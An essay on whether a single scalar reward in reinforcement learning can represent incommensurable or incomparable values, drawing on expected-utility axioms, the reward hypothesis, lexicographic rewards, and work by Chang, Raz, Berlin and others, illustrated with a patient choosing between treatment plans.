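# Incommensurable Values, Parity and the Single Objective in AI

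## How a single reward ranks outcomes

Values are incommensurable when they cannot be measured in a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives liberty and equality as examples. Designers build or train many AI systems to maximise one number. Can such a system act well when the values at stake share no scale?

A reward that assigns one number to each outcome puts all outcomes in a single order. For any two outcomes, either one scores higher or they score the same. Some philosophers think that values can't always be ordered this way. Others think that they can, and that people are merely ignorant or imprecise about the order. Knowing exactly what a designer commits to by writing down a reward helps in judging between these views.

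### Agents, rewards and returns

The single reward comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), defines the basic terms. The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward and observes a new state. A state can be a long list of readings and an action a long list of settings, but the reward is always a single number, or scalar.

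The return is the total of the agent's rewards. For a task with an end, such as a game of chess, it can be a plain sum. If a task has no end, the sum may be infinite, so designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Because most tasks involve chance, the goal is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities.

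One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Each can earns 1. If the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, it loses 3. These two figures set a rate of exchange. Ignoring discounting, a policy that brings in four more cans at the price of one more rescue is an improvement, and a policy that brings in only two more is not. Nobody had to believe that cans and rescues share a natural unit. The designer picked a rate, and every mixture of cans and rescues now has its place in the ranking. (Some systems learn the rate from human comparisons instead, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply such data generally have to pick one option and cannot answer "incomparable".)

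### From preferences to numbers

The classic reason to expect that a single number can rank outcomes is a theorem about choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from an agent's preferences. The agent prefers x to y if it ranks x above y, and is indifferent between them if it ranks them equally. It weakly prefers x to y if it either prefers x or is indifferent.

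The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) explain in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that lotteries are needed because ranking outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. Someone who ranks x above y and y above z might or might not swap y for a coin toss between x and z. A utility function gives each lottery a number, so that a lottery the agent prefers gets a higher number and lotteries between which it is indifferent get equal numbers.

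The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This excludes having no view about a pair.
- Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, weakly prefers A to C. This excludes going round in circles.
- Independence: an agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when it weakly prefers a chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. This excludes goals on which the mere possibility of C changes the order of A and B.
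- Continuity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that it ranks level with B. This excludes lexical priority, where no amount of a lesser value makes up for any loss of a greater one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) names continuity as the axiom that makes a single number sufficient.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when some utility function represents them and the utility of every lottery equals the expected utility of its outcomes. The proof constructs this function. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. We assign the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. The banana's utility is the chance of the apple in the gamble between apple and chocolate that the person considers exactly as good as a banana for certain. If that chance is 70 per cent, the banana's utility is 0.7. Now suppose another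 person would accept the gamble at 90 per cent, would refuse it at 40, and has no view over a wide range of probabilities in between. Their preferences are incomplete, so this procedure gives no single number for the banana.

The numbers mean little by themselves, because multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026) apply this point to reward in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, arguing that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences over policies that the whole reward function represents.

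The philosopher Ruth Chang (2015) argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory, because the theory presupposes a cardinal measure (one that captures how much better, as well as which is better) of the value or preferability of options. That objection is fair if the numbers are supposed to measure amounts of value. But von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the measure from preferences that satisfy their axioms. Someone who denies that two values share a unit therefore still has to find an axiom that fails.

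Completeness is the obvious axiom to question, and theorists have long doubted it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without it, and other theorists replace the single utility function with a set of them (a multi-utility representation). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality governs the judgments a person actually makes but does not require a judgment about every pair of options. Most decision theorists still require that a person could fill the gaps without violating the other requirements.

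### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis applies the same idea to agents that act over time. It is the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. In that form it is hard to test, since "goals" could mean almost anything. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) made it precise enough to prove results about it.

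"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" defines a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are finite records of observations and actions, and over lotteries of histories. In a given environment, each policy produces one such lottery for every length of history. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the agent always weakly prefers its lottery to the other's. To rank policies by reward, the paper gives each transition (one observation and one action) a reward and a discount. One policy then ranks at least as high as another if, from some length onwards, its expected discounted sum of rewards is always at least as large. The reward hypothesis is then the claim that for every goal, there are rewards and discounts that rank policies in the same order as the goal.

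If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the four axioms are enough. The designer sets the reward for each step equal to the change in utility it brings, but an agent would need to remember its whole history to compute that reward. A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition, and for that Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same transition t in front of two histories, A and B, multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends on t but not on A or B. When γ(t) is 1 and a fair coin decides which of the two histories will happen, the agent does not care which of them has t in front of it, even if one is far better than the other.

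With the fifth axiom, utility takes the form that reinforcement learning uses:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history h with the transition t in front, and r(t) is the reward for t. The paper's Markov Reward Theorem, which its authors also formalised in the proof-checking language Lean 4, is that preferences can be represented this way if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. So the hypothesis holds for exactly the goals that meet the axioms.

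Bowling and colleagues discuss a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A single reward can capture several aims if the trade-offs among them respect the axioms, but some natural ways of combining aims violate them. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 1. Plan A brings 5 units of food at risk 1, and plan B brings 10 at risk 2. B breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose each plan has only a half chance of going ahead, and otherwise the animal stays at home, with no food and no risk. The mixture with A yields 2.5 units at risk 0.5, and the mixture with B yields 5 units at risk 1. Both are within the limit, so the mixture with B is better. The order has flipped, which violates independence, and the violation does not come from gaps in the ranking.

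Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem and raise this objection for living things, whose bodies have lethal limits. They also argue that completeness fails in biology, since there is no fact about which of two organisms in different niches is better. This second argument seems weaker, because the lack of a ranking between grass and grasshoppers does not show that any one agent has a gap in its own preferences.

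### Justice, mercy and completeness

Bowling and colleagues discuss completeness only briefly. They note that the axiom allows indifference, as when an apple and a banana would satisfy someone equally, and that indifference differs from having no preference at all. For the latter, they cite Chang on the incomparability of "justice" and "mercy", and they also mention Aumann's alternative. They do not argue that good goals are complete, so the theorem leaves that question open.

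Chang, however, uses the example to argue that incommensurable values may still be comparable. In her terms, two items are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive value relation holds between them in the relevant respect. She supposes that justice and mercy are incommensurable, with no unit that measures both. Justice might still be better than mercy for promoting a secure and legitimate state, and mercy better for being godly. Her example therefore gives no reason to doubt completeness.

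The same slide matters more in Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where the third dogma is the reward hypothesis. They argue that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and that designers ought to ask whether this is appropriate. As an example, they ask what currency could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They conclude that a reward function can encode only goals that allow neither incomparability nor incommensurability.

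The part about incomparability follows if the designer wants the agent's preferences to mirror which outcomes are better. An agent that prefers one of two incomparable outcomes, or ranks them as equal, has a view that the values do not support. The part about incommensurability does not follow. A person with no unit for walks and breakfasts can still prefer this walk to that breakfast. If their preferences are consistent across every such pair, then by the theorem numbers can represent them. Abel and colleagues do not want to abandon reward, but they ask researchers to know what they give up by using it and to stay open to other ways of expressing goals. Abel and Ho list several that can express more than a Markov reward can, including constrained goals like the animal's, lexicographic goals, and "satisficing" goals, which require only an outcome that is good enough.

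### Two treatment plans

A small case shows what a scalar reward commits an agent to. A patient has to choose between two treatment plans. A doctor scores each plan out of ten on length of life and on independence, meaning the ability to manage daily life without help (not the axiom of that name). Plan A gives a longer life with less independence, and plan B the reverse. Plan A+ is the same as plan A but gives a slightly longer life.

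| Plan | Length of life | Independence | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 4 | 6.25 |

An agent that maximises the score in the last column is indifferent between A and B, and it must rank A+ above B. Other weights give other orders. If length of life gets a weight of 0.4 and independence 0.6, B scores 6.4 and beats both A (5.6) and A+ (5.8). But no choice of weights, and no other single-number formula that counts longer life as better, can give both A and A+ the same score as B, because A+ scores more than A.

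The scores are a simplification. Using them assumes that a doctor can rate a plan numerically for independence, and that points for independence can be added to points for life. According to several of the arguments against a single scale, such scores do not exist. The table shows only what follows for a scalar agent if they do exist.

### Three separate claims

People who doubt that one number can do justice to the patient's choice may have any of three claims in mind.

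One sense of incommensurability is that two values share no common unit, so that no quantity of independence amounts to a year of life. A ranking may still be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the ancient Greeks, who did not recognise irrational numbers, had no common measure for the side and the diagonal of a square, yet could rank the diagonal as longer. A patient might likewise judge B better than A without a common unit.

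Incommensurability can also mean that there is no complete ranking: for some pairs of plans, neither is better and they are not equally good. This is the claim that conflicts with the completeness axiom, if preferences are to follow value. Chang points out that two plans that cannot be compared at all also lack a common unit, because a shared unit would be one way of comparing them.

The last is that there is no replacement. Suppose the patient rightly chooses B. The added independence may still not make up for the years given up. Some philosophers assume that wherever there is a true ranking, the gain cancels the loss, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many question this. If the doubters are right, a reward could rank every plan correctly without recording such a loss. A and B both score 6, and that score doesn't show that the patient gave up years of life by choosing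 B.

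## Values without a common unit and goods without substitutes

A patient who cares about length of life and about independence, and values neither merely as a means to the other, is a value pluralist on a small scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* explains that pluralists believe in several basic values, which don't reduce to each other or to a "supervalue". Monists believe there is only one basic value. Pluralism alone doesn't rule out a single reward, and neither do most of the stronger claims that people make along with it.

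### Many values, one ranking

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin is the best-known modern pluralist. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he attacked the belief that all true values must fit together in some final harmony. He thought people have to choose between "ends equally ultimate", that realising some means sacrificing others, and that no better society could remove the conflict. He also objected to grading all values on one scale, because moral decision would then be something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

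Values can be many and conflict without violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. If no plan gives the patient both a long life and full independence, the patient has to give something up, but may still rank every plan and every gamble between plans. Berlin himself ranks conflicting values when he defends compulsory schooling and the ban on public executions. Both restrict liberty, but he thinks ignorance and cruel pleasures are worse for us than the restraint needed to prevent them.

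Berlin thinks, in the lecture, that clear-cut and certain answers are impossible in principle, even for wholly good and rational people. If he means that some conflicts have no answer, then the completeness axiom fails for anyone whose preferences follow value. He may only mean that nobody can be sure of the answer. The number of values isn't enough to support the stronger reading, because a single value doesn't guarantee a full ranking either. Chang points out in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on incommensurability, that one value can vary in quality as well as in amount. Lying in the sun gives a slow, luxurious pleasure, while long-awaited good news gives a sharp one. Someone who thinks that pleasure is the only value could still find the two incomparable.

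### Mozart and a bad painter

Berlin's slide-rule remark is easier to defend as a claim about units. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, even though no unit fits a whole number of times into both. But both are lengths, and values as different as long life and independence might seem harder to rank without a common unit.

Chang argues that a difference in kind doesn't rule out a ranking. Some people think that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable in creativity because music and painting display such different merits. Chang replaces Michelangelo with Talentlessi, an invented painter who has the same kinds of merit, such as technical skill, but only to a trivial degree. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi. Yet the difference in kind between music and painting is the same in both pairs, so that difference alone can't make Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable.

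The argument compares a notable example of one value with a trivial, or in Chang's word "nominal", example of another. It works for the patient too. A treatment that adds twenty good years but leaves the patient unable to open jars is better than no treatment, and we can see this without an exchange rate between years of life and the ability to open jars. So the lack of a common unit does not by itself violate any axiom. But the argument only shows that some pairs across different values can be ranked, and completeness requires a ranking for every pair.

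The case for incommensurable values is stronger when choices involve gambles. A patient may rank plan B above plan A, and A above no treatment, without any view on whether to swap A for a coin toss between B and no treatment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive their measure of how much better B is from the patient's preferences over such gambles, so they can't use that measure to show that the patient must have those preferences. The lack of a common unit is therefore not a problem when outcomes are certain, and when they are risky the dispute is again about whether preferences must be complete.

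### Independence before everything else

Some people deny that values trade off at all, and give one value lexical priority over the rest.

A patient might rank plans by independence and use length of life only to break ties. Plan B scores 8 points for independence, while A and A+ each score 4, and A+ gives a slightly longer life than A. The order is therefore B, A+, A. Any two plans can be ordered this way, just as any two words can be ordered in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

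The patient's preferences violate continuity, which requires some gamble between B and A that the patient ranks level with A+. If the gamble gives B with probability p and A otherwise, its expected independence is 4 + 4p. For any p above zero, this is more than the 4 that A+ offers, so the patient takes the gamble. If p is zero, the gamble is the same as plan A, which is worse than A+, so no value of p makes the two level. This patient would give up the certain extra life in A+ for a one-in-a-million chance of getting B instead of A.

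*Beyond Scalar Rewards* sets out a theorem, proved by Melvin Hausner in 1954, that keeps the other three axioms but does not assume continuity. The agent still maximises expected utility, but its utility is a vector (a list of numbers) that it compares in dictionary order. The patient's list has independence first and length of life second. Ordinary expected utility is the case where the list has one entry.

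Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the list must be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, by Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, describes a case that needs exactly two entries. In this case, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery, while preferences among the safe lotteries obey continuity. The first entry tracks the probability of safety. The second is an ordinary utility, which decides only between options that are equally safe. The paper extends the result to agents that act step by step, whose rewards are then vectors too.

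The usual alternative is to keep one number and subtract a penalty for danger. In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a target, and the shortest route crosses an unsafe region. Under a penalty, the agent cuts through part of the region because the benefit of a shorter path outweighs the penalty. If safety comes first, it goes round. A hard limit of zero danger also sends it round, but limits on averages break independence as well as continuity, as in the case of the hungry animal. An agent with such a limit may have to randomise, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. With dictionary-order rewards and suitable discounting, some non-random policy is best from every starting point.

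*Beyond Scalar Rewards* allows that a scalar may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Suppose an agent's available policies either have the same expected independence or differ in it by at least 0.01, and never differ by more than 10 points in length of life. If independence counts more than 1,000 times as much as length, the weighted sum puts these policies in dictionary order. But the weight is only reliable in that environment. If a new drug makes a difference of 0.001 to independence, an agent with a weight just over 1,000 will give up that difference for little more than one point of length of life.

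### The butcher and the million dollars

Few values seem to deserve strict priority. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang 2001) describes a forced and barely rewarding friendship with the local butcher. The friendship is worth having, but a million dollars' worth of consumer goods is worth more, so friendship as such does not have priority over money. A particular close friendship, however, may be better than any amount of money, which Chang calls being "emphatically" better.

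A single numerical scale can represent this weaker claim and satisfy all four axioms. Let Eve's friendship count for 100, the butcher's for 1, and m dollars for 4m/(m + 1,000,000). A million dollars then counts for 2, which is more than the butcher's friendship, but no sum ever reaches 4, so no amount of money outweighs Eve's friendship.

These utilities differ from strict priority when there is risk. An agent with these utilities would accept any chance below 2 per cent of losing Eve's friendship in return for a million dollars, while an agent that put Eve strictly first would refuse even the smallest chance. The first agent may be less cold than it sounds, since people who move away for a better-paid job also put their friendships at some risk, and their friends don't usually conclude that they never cared.

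### What a right choice leaves behind

A good is non-fungible if an equally valuable replacement doesn't make up for its loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Griffin thinks people often mistake non-fungibility for incommensurability. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream loses nothing by choosing two scoops of it over one. If they choose the two scoops over a scoop of chocolate, they may feel they have missed something, even though they clearly prefer the vanilla.

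Michael Stocker and Thomas Hurka disagree about what such losses prove. Stocker had argued that, after a right choice, it is rational to regret the option one gave up only if more than one value was at stake. Hurka replied with a case that seems to involve only one value. You can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another. You rightly give the ten, and you reasonably regret that the other person got nothing. Hooker (1996) considered this reply conclusive. Stocker (1996) did not, because he thinks each person matters separately, so the case involves more than one value. He notes that he couldn't rationally regret seeing a film at one cinema when he would have had the same pleasure at another. But a parent who has to spend most of their free time with a sick child can regret the loss to the child's brother.

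For a scalar reward, it hardly matters which of them is right, because neither infers from the regret that the options lack a ranking, and so neither gives a reason to drop an axiom. But a distinction of Hurka's, which Hooker explains, shows that the totals leave something out. Suppose you can give me either one pleasure, worth five units, or that pleasure and another, worth ten together. If you give me both, there is nothing to regret, because I got the first pleasure anyway. In the case with two people, regret is reasonable even though the numbers are again five and ten, so no formula that receives only the totals can distinguish the two cases.

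Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes "the obvious question", what to do, from "the tragic question", whether any of the options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses of each option, helps answer the obvious question but not the tragic one, which it often hides. Nussbaum thinks the tragic question is worth asking because it can lead a society to reduce how often people face choices in which every option is seriously wrong. For example, a hospital with one free bed and two urgent patients every night might always admit the right one without anybody concluding that it needs another bed.

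Pomona College's *Cost Benefit Analysis Notes for October 6* reads her as still wanting cost-benefit analysis to decide what we do, so her objection is not to the ranking. She adds a judgement about the situation, which can differ between two situations with the same best option. Duties of repair can similarly remain after someone chooses the best option. A doctor who rightly misses an appointment to treat an emergency still owes the first patient an apology and a new appointment.

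### Friends who will not sell

The philosopher Joseph Raz makes a bolder claim. He thinks that for some goods, refusing the comparison is part of having the good. (Raz uses "incommensurable" of options, and means by it that they are incomparable.)

Chang reconstructs Raz's argument with an eccentric billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who will end a friendship. A friend refuses, and is indignant at being asked. Yet many people move far away for a better-paid job, and they aren't indignant when someone suggests it. Raz explains the difference by what the two acts symbolise. Taking the cash treats the friendship as something for sale, whereas taking the job treats it as one part of life among others. The refusal must rest on some belief about friendship and money. That belief can't be that the friendship is worth less than the money, or the same. Raz thinks it can't be that the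 friendship is worth more either, because then friends would gladly pay for a friendship, and they don't. He concludes that friends believe the two are incomparable, and that only people with this belief are capable of friendship. In his view, people for whom money matters more make no mistake, as long as they realise that they can't have friends.

If this is right, anyone who has friends has incomplete preferences. Chang raises several objections. Thinking that a friendship is worth more than a dollar surely doesn't disqualify anyone from being a friend. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable doesn't express any special regard for friendship. And someone who values friendship more than money needn't be willing to buy it. They may rank avoiding a direct exchange first, the friendship second and the money third.

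Raz had suggested that ranking on his opponents' behalf. He accepted that it fits how people behave, but denied that it fits what they believe, since most people don't think that someone who gives up friendship for money acts against reason. Chang replies that people should sometimes think this, because someone who has the necessities of life but neither friends nor luxuries, and an equal chance of getting either, would be wrong to choose the luxuries.

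Chang seems to have the better argument about value. Raz's remaining point, about conduct, is a good one. A person who would sell a friendship is already a worse friend, however they rank friendship and money.

Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. On her view, love for a mother and love for a friend differ in kind. If saving your mother's life would end a friendship, you ask what you owe each person rather than weighing one against the other. Anderson adds that when there is no good reason to compare two goods, a judgement about which is better has no truth value, and the goods are incomparable. Preferences that follow value would then violate completeness. But Chang doubts that such cases exist. Comparing a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti sounds pointless, but a judge would have good reason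 to do it if both were entered in a youth art contest. Chang also argues that Anderson wrongly assumes comparison requires a common unit or a duty to maximise.

Anderson argues that letting markets distribute some things can make it impossible to value them in other ways, as Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets* summarises. On this view, pricing certain goods is wrong because of what the practice does to them. Someone can accept that and still hold that every pair of outcomes can be ranked, so the argument doesn't depend on incomparability.

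Psychologists have found that people react strongly to putting a price on a life. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a transplant for a small boy or on the hospital's other needs. People judged him more harshly if he thought about it for a long time, even when he went on to save the boy. When he had to choose between two boys, they judged him more favourably for taking a long time. Tetlock calls trading money against a life a taboo trade-off, and trading one life against another a tragic one. These findings show people's attitudes but don't settle how the values compare. If anything, they are evidence against incomparability, because people who blame the administrator for hesitating presumably think the right answer was obvious.

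### The lower of two scores

A designer might still want a single score, but one that doesn't let a long life make up for a loss of independence. A weighted sum is the wrong formula for that. If the patient also had a plan C, with the longest life and the least independence, a sum with equal weights would rank it first, while scoring each plan by the lower of its two ratings would rank it last.

| Plan | Length of life | Independence | Equal weights | Lower score |
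|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 4 | 6.25 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |

Even on a scale with no upper limit, no length of life could raise C above 3. Yet the lower score is a single number, and an agent that maximises its expected value satisfies all four axioms. So a scalar reward need not let enough of one good make up for a loss of another. For an agent that acts over many steps, the reward for each step is the change in the lower of the two running totals, and the agent must track both totals.

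The designer must take the minimum before averaging, however. A coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 6 for length and 6 for independence. If the agent takes the lower of these expected scores, the toss gets 6, although A and B get only 4 each. That violates the independence axiom, which implies that a toss between two equally good plans is exactly as good as either. If the agent finds the lower score of each outcome first and then averages, the toss gets 4, the same as A and B.

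The rule ranks A+ level with A, so the extra life counts for nothing. Using the higher score to break ties would put A+ ahead, but that is dictionary order again, and it breaks continuity. The rule also still trades one value for the other, since a plan with 4.5 on both scales beats A, which means giving up 3.5 points of life for half a point of independence. And it needs a common scale of a kind, because it compares levels of independence with lengths of life. If the doctor had rated independence out of 20 instead of 10, A would score 8 and B would still score 4. The designer therefore has to choose which levels on the two scales match, just as the designer of a weighted sum has to choose a rate of exchange.

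Nor does the minimum record the years of life that a patient gives up by taking B, any more than the equal weights did.

### Writing the loss into the outcome

Defenders of a single number respond to all of this by saying that anything that matters belongs in the description of the outcome, and the reward can then depend on it. "Keeping a friend" and "keeping a friend after turning down a million dollars" are different outcomes and can have different utilities.

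This works well for Raz's friend. The earlier figures stay the same, 100 for Eve's friendship and 2 for a million dollars, and any direct exchange of friendship for money subtracts 200. An agent that has the friendship scores 100 if it keeps it and −198 if it sells it. An agent that has only the million scores 2 if it keeps the money and −100 if it buys a friend. The agent therefore refuses to trade in either direction, but it can still take a job in another city. These scores express the three-part ranking that Raz considered and rejected.

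The charge doesn't make the sale unthinkable, though. If someone offers the agent a million dollars now in return for some chance that it will have to sell Eve's friendship later, it accepts when the chance is below 1 in 150. A different charge would change that threshold, but continuity guarantees that there is one. Anyone who thinks that no such offer deserves consideration has to give up continuity, and then needs to represent value with a vector instead of a single number.

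Duties of repair can go into the reward too, if the designer is careful with the figures. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for missing an appointment. If an apology and a new appointment earn back all 5, the agent treats a mended promise as equal to one it kept, which makes promises fungible. If they earn 6, it will miss appointments in order to mend them. Earning back 3 seems about right, because the agent then avoids missing appointments, mends the ones it does miss, and is left with a loss of 2 that nothing removes.

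Regret is harder to represent in a single objective. One could subtract the value of the best option that the agent gave up. In Hurka's case, giving the ten units would then score 10 − 5 = 5 and giving the five would score 5 − 10 = −5, which is the correct order. But regret is a fitting response to a loss, and the formula turns it into a penalty that the agent can avoid. If the agent had never been able to help the second person, it would have scored the full 10, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason to put that person out of reach beforehand. Nussbaum instead wants people to respond to tragic choices by finding a way to help both.

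Describing outcomes so finely also creates a problem. The axioms require preferences over every lottery, and some lotteries now have prizes that make little sense, such as receiving, as payment in a direct exchange, a friendship that one did not get by exchange. Stocker has a related worry about theories of value. He says a clever theorist can make any theory look monistic by moving all the differences between values into the function that leads from goods to right action. Designers can do the same with a reward. If they may add a term for every objection, a scalar will fit nearly any pattern of choice, so the fit is no evidence that the goods trade against each other at a rate. A doctor who wants to tell the patient what choosing plan B means giving up also needs more than a single score, and has to keep the two ratings because nobody can recover a 4 and an 8 from a 6.

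## The small-improvement argument

Two values can lack a common unit and still allow a complete ranking, so anyone who denies completeness needs a pair of options that can't be ranked, even as equals. The small-improvement argument is the best-known attempt to find one. Suppose the patient has thought hard about plans A and B, and neither seems better. If the plans were equally good, a slight improvement to A should make it better than B. Often the improved A still doesn't seem better, which suggests that the original plans were not equally good.

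### Four premises

Let A+ be a slightly better version of A. The argument has four premises:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.

The last two premises imply that A and B are not equally good. Since neither is better, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

The first three premises are judgements about a particular case. The fourth holds for any options, provided that "at least as good as" is transitive. Two options are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. One option is better than another if it is at least as good as the other, but the other is not at least as good as it. Suppose that A and B are equally good and A+ is better than A. Then A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so A+ is at least as good as B. If B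 were also at least as good as A+, then A, which is at least as good as B, would be at least as good as A+. This is impossible because A+ is better than A, so A+ is better than B.

Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), reaches the same result by substitution. She holds that if two items are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect. So if A and B are equally good, replacing A with B in "A+ is better than A" gives "A+ is better than B". Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (2023), points out that this principle is an assumption about value. It doesn't follow from the logic of identity alone, because equally good options are still different options.

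Chang also insists that every comparison in the argument be made in the same respect. Some versions improve an option by adding a dollar or a beach holiday, which may be irrelevant to the respect in which the options were being compared. If A+ is better than A as a source of income, but no better than B as a way to spend one's life, we can't conclude anything about how A compares with B.

### From a bribe to a career

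The idea first appeared in decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Chang traces the philosophical argument to Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 described an attempt to buy a woman's virtue. She seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. De Sousa concluded that the virtue and the money are incomparable.

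Joseph Raz made the argument well known in 1986 with the example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Raz treated this pattern as the test of incomparability. Chang, who gave the argument its present name, draws a different conclusion. She adds a separate argument that the options are comparable after all, by a fourth relation she calls parity.

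### A career, a war and a dessert

Chang's career example is a choice between law and philosophy, with the details filled in so that neither is better as a career. If the lawyer's salary is then raised by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it hardly seems to follow that it is better than philosophy. However, careers last for decades and nobody knows how theirs will turn out, so perhaps one of them is better and we can't tell which.

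That worry applies even more to a student whom Jean-Paul Sartre described in a 1945 lecture. During the German occupation of France, the young man had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving for England to join the Free French forces. Suppose he learns of a slightly safer route to England. Leaving is now a little better than it was, but he is no nearer to a decision, so the two choices don't seem to have been equally good. But he knows very little about what would happen. Sartre remarked that he might end up in an office filling in forms. The student might also be wrong about the relative importance of a mother and a country.

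Chang therefore looks for a choice where you know almost everything relevant. She has used coffee and tea, and in *Hard Choices* she uses lemon sorbet and apple pie. The only question is which tastes better to you right now, and you judge that neither does. Adding whipped cream makes the pie taste better than before, yet you may still judge that it tastes no better than the sorbet. The future doesn't matter here, and nobody is better placed than you to say how something tastes to you. Chang thinks people have the same authority over some serious choices, such as one between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, when all that matters is which hurts less.

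The patient can make the same three judgements about the treatment plans, where A+ gives a slightly longer life than A. With equal weights, A+ scores 6.25 and B scores 6, so A+ ranks above B, contrary to the patient's judgement that A+ is not better.

Other formulas conflict with a different one of the patient's judgements. If length of life has a weight of 0.48 and independence 0.52, A scores 5.92 and B scores 6.08, so B is better than A. If each plan's score is the lower of its two ratings, A+ is no better than A. Every single-number formula conflicts with at least one of the judgements, because if A and B score the same, any score for A+ that is higher than A's is also higher than B's. So if the patient is right on all three points, no scalar reward ranks the plans correctly.

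### Not better, or not known to be better?

The philosopher Donald Regan thinks a fully rational person would never make all three judgements. Such a person would say only that they are uncertain how the options compare.

Ignorance could produce the same pattern. Suppose plan B is better than plan A by more than the small improvement is worth, so B is also better than A+. The patient can't see that B is better than either, because long life and independence are hard to compare, but can easily see that A+ is better than A, because those plans differ in only one way. The patient has failed to judge that B is better, which is different from correctly judging that it isn't. Everything therefore seems to the patient as the argument describes, even though the first premise is false.

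The taste case is meant to exclude this. Chang allows that judgements of taste have a margin of error, and says that if the improvement from one dollop of cream falls within it, you should add a second dollop and some cinnamon. This makes it certain that the pie has improved, but it helps less with the comparison between the pie and the sorbet. The margin there may be much wider, since people can usually tell two versions of one dish apart more finely than they can rank two different dishes. Your authority over your own tastes protects the example, because if your considered judgement settles what tastes better to you, there is no further fact for you to miss. That seems plausible for desserts, but much less so for careers or for the student's duty to his mother.

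For those cases, Chang also replies that we need only practical certainty to decide what to do, not knowledge. Practical certainty is enough confidence given what is at stake. If you are practically certain that you turned off the kitchen lights, it would be irrational to go home and check. If you wonder whether you left a baby in a hot car, you need to be far more confident. Chang thinks we can be practically certain, in some hard choices, that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. But people who are practically certain about the lights are sometimes wrong, and her standard becomes harder to meet as the stakes rise. Practical certainty may justify a patient in treating the plans as neither better nor equal, but it doesn't rule out that one is better or that they are equal.

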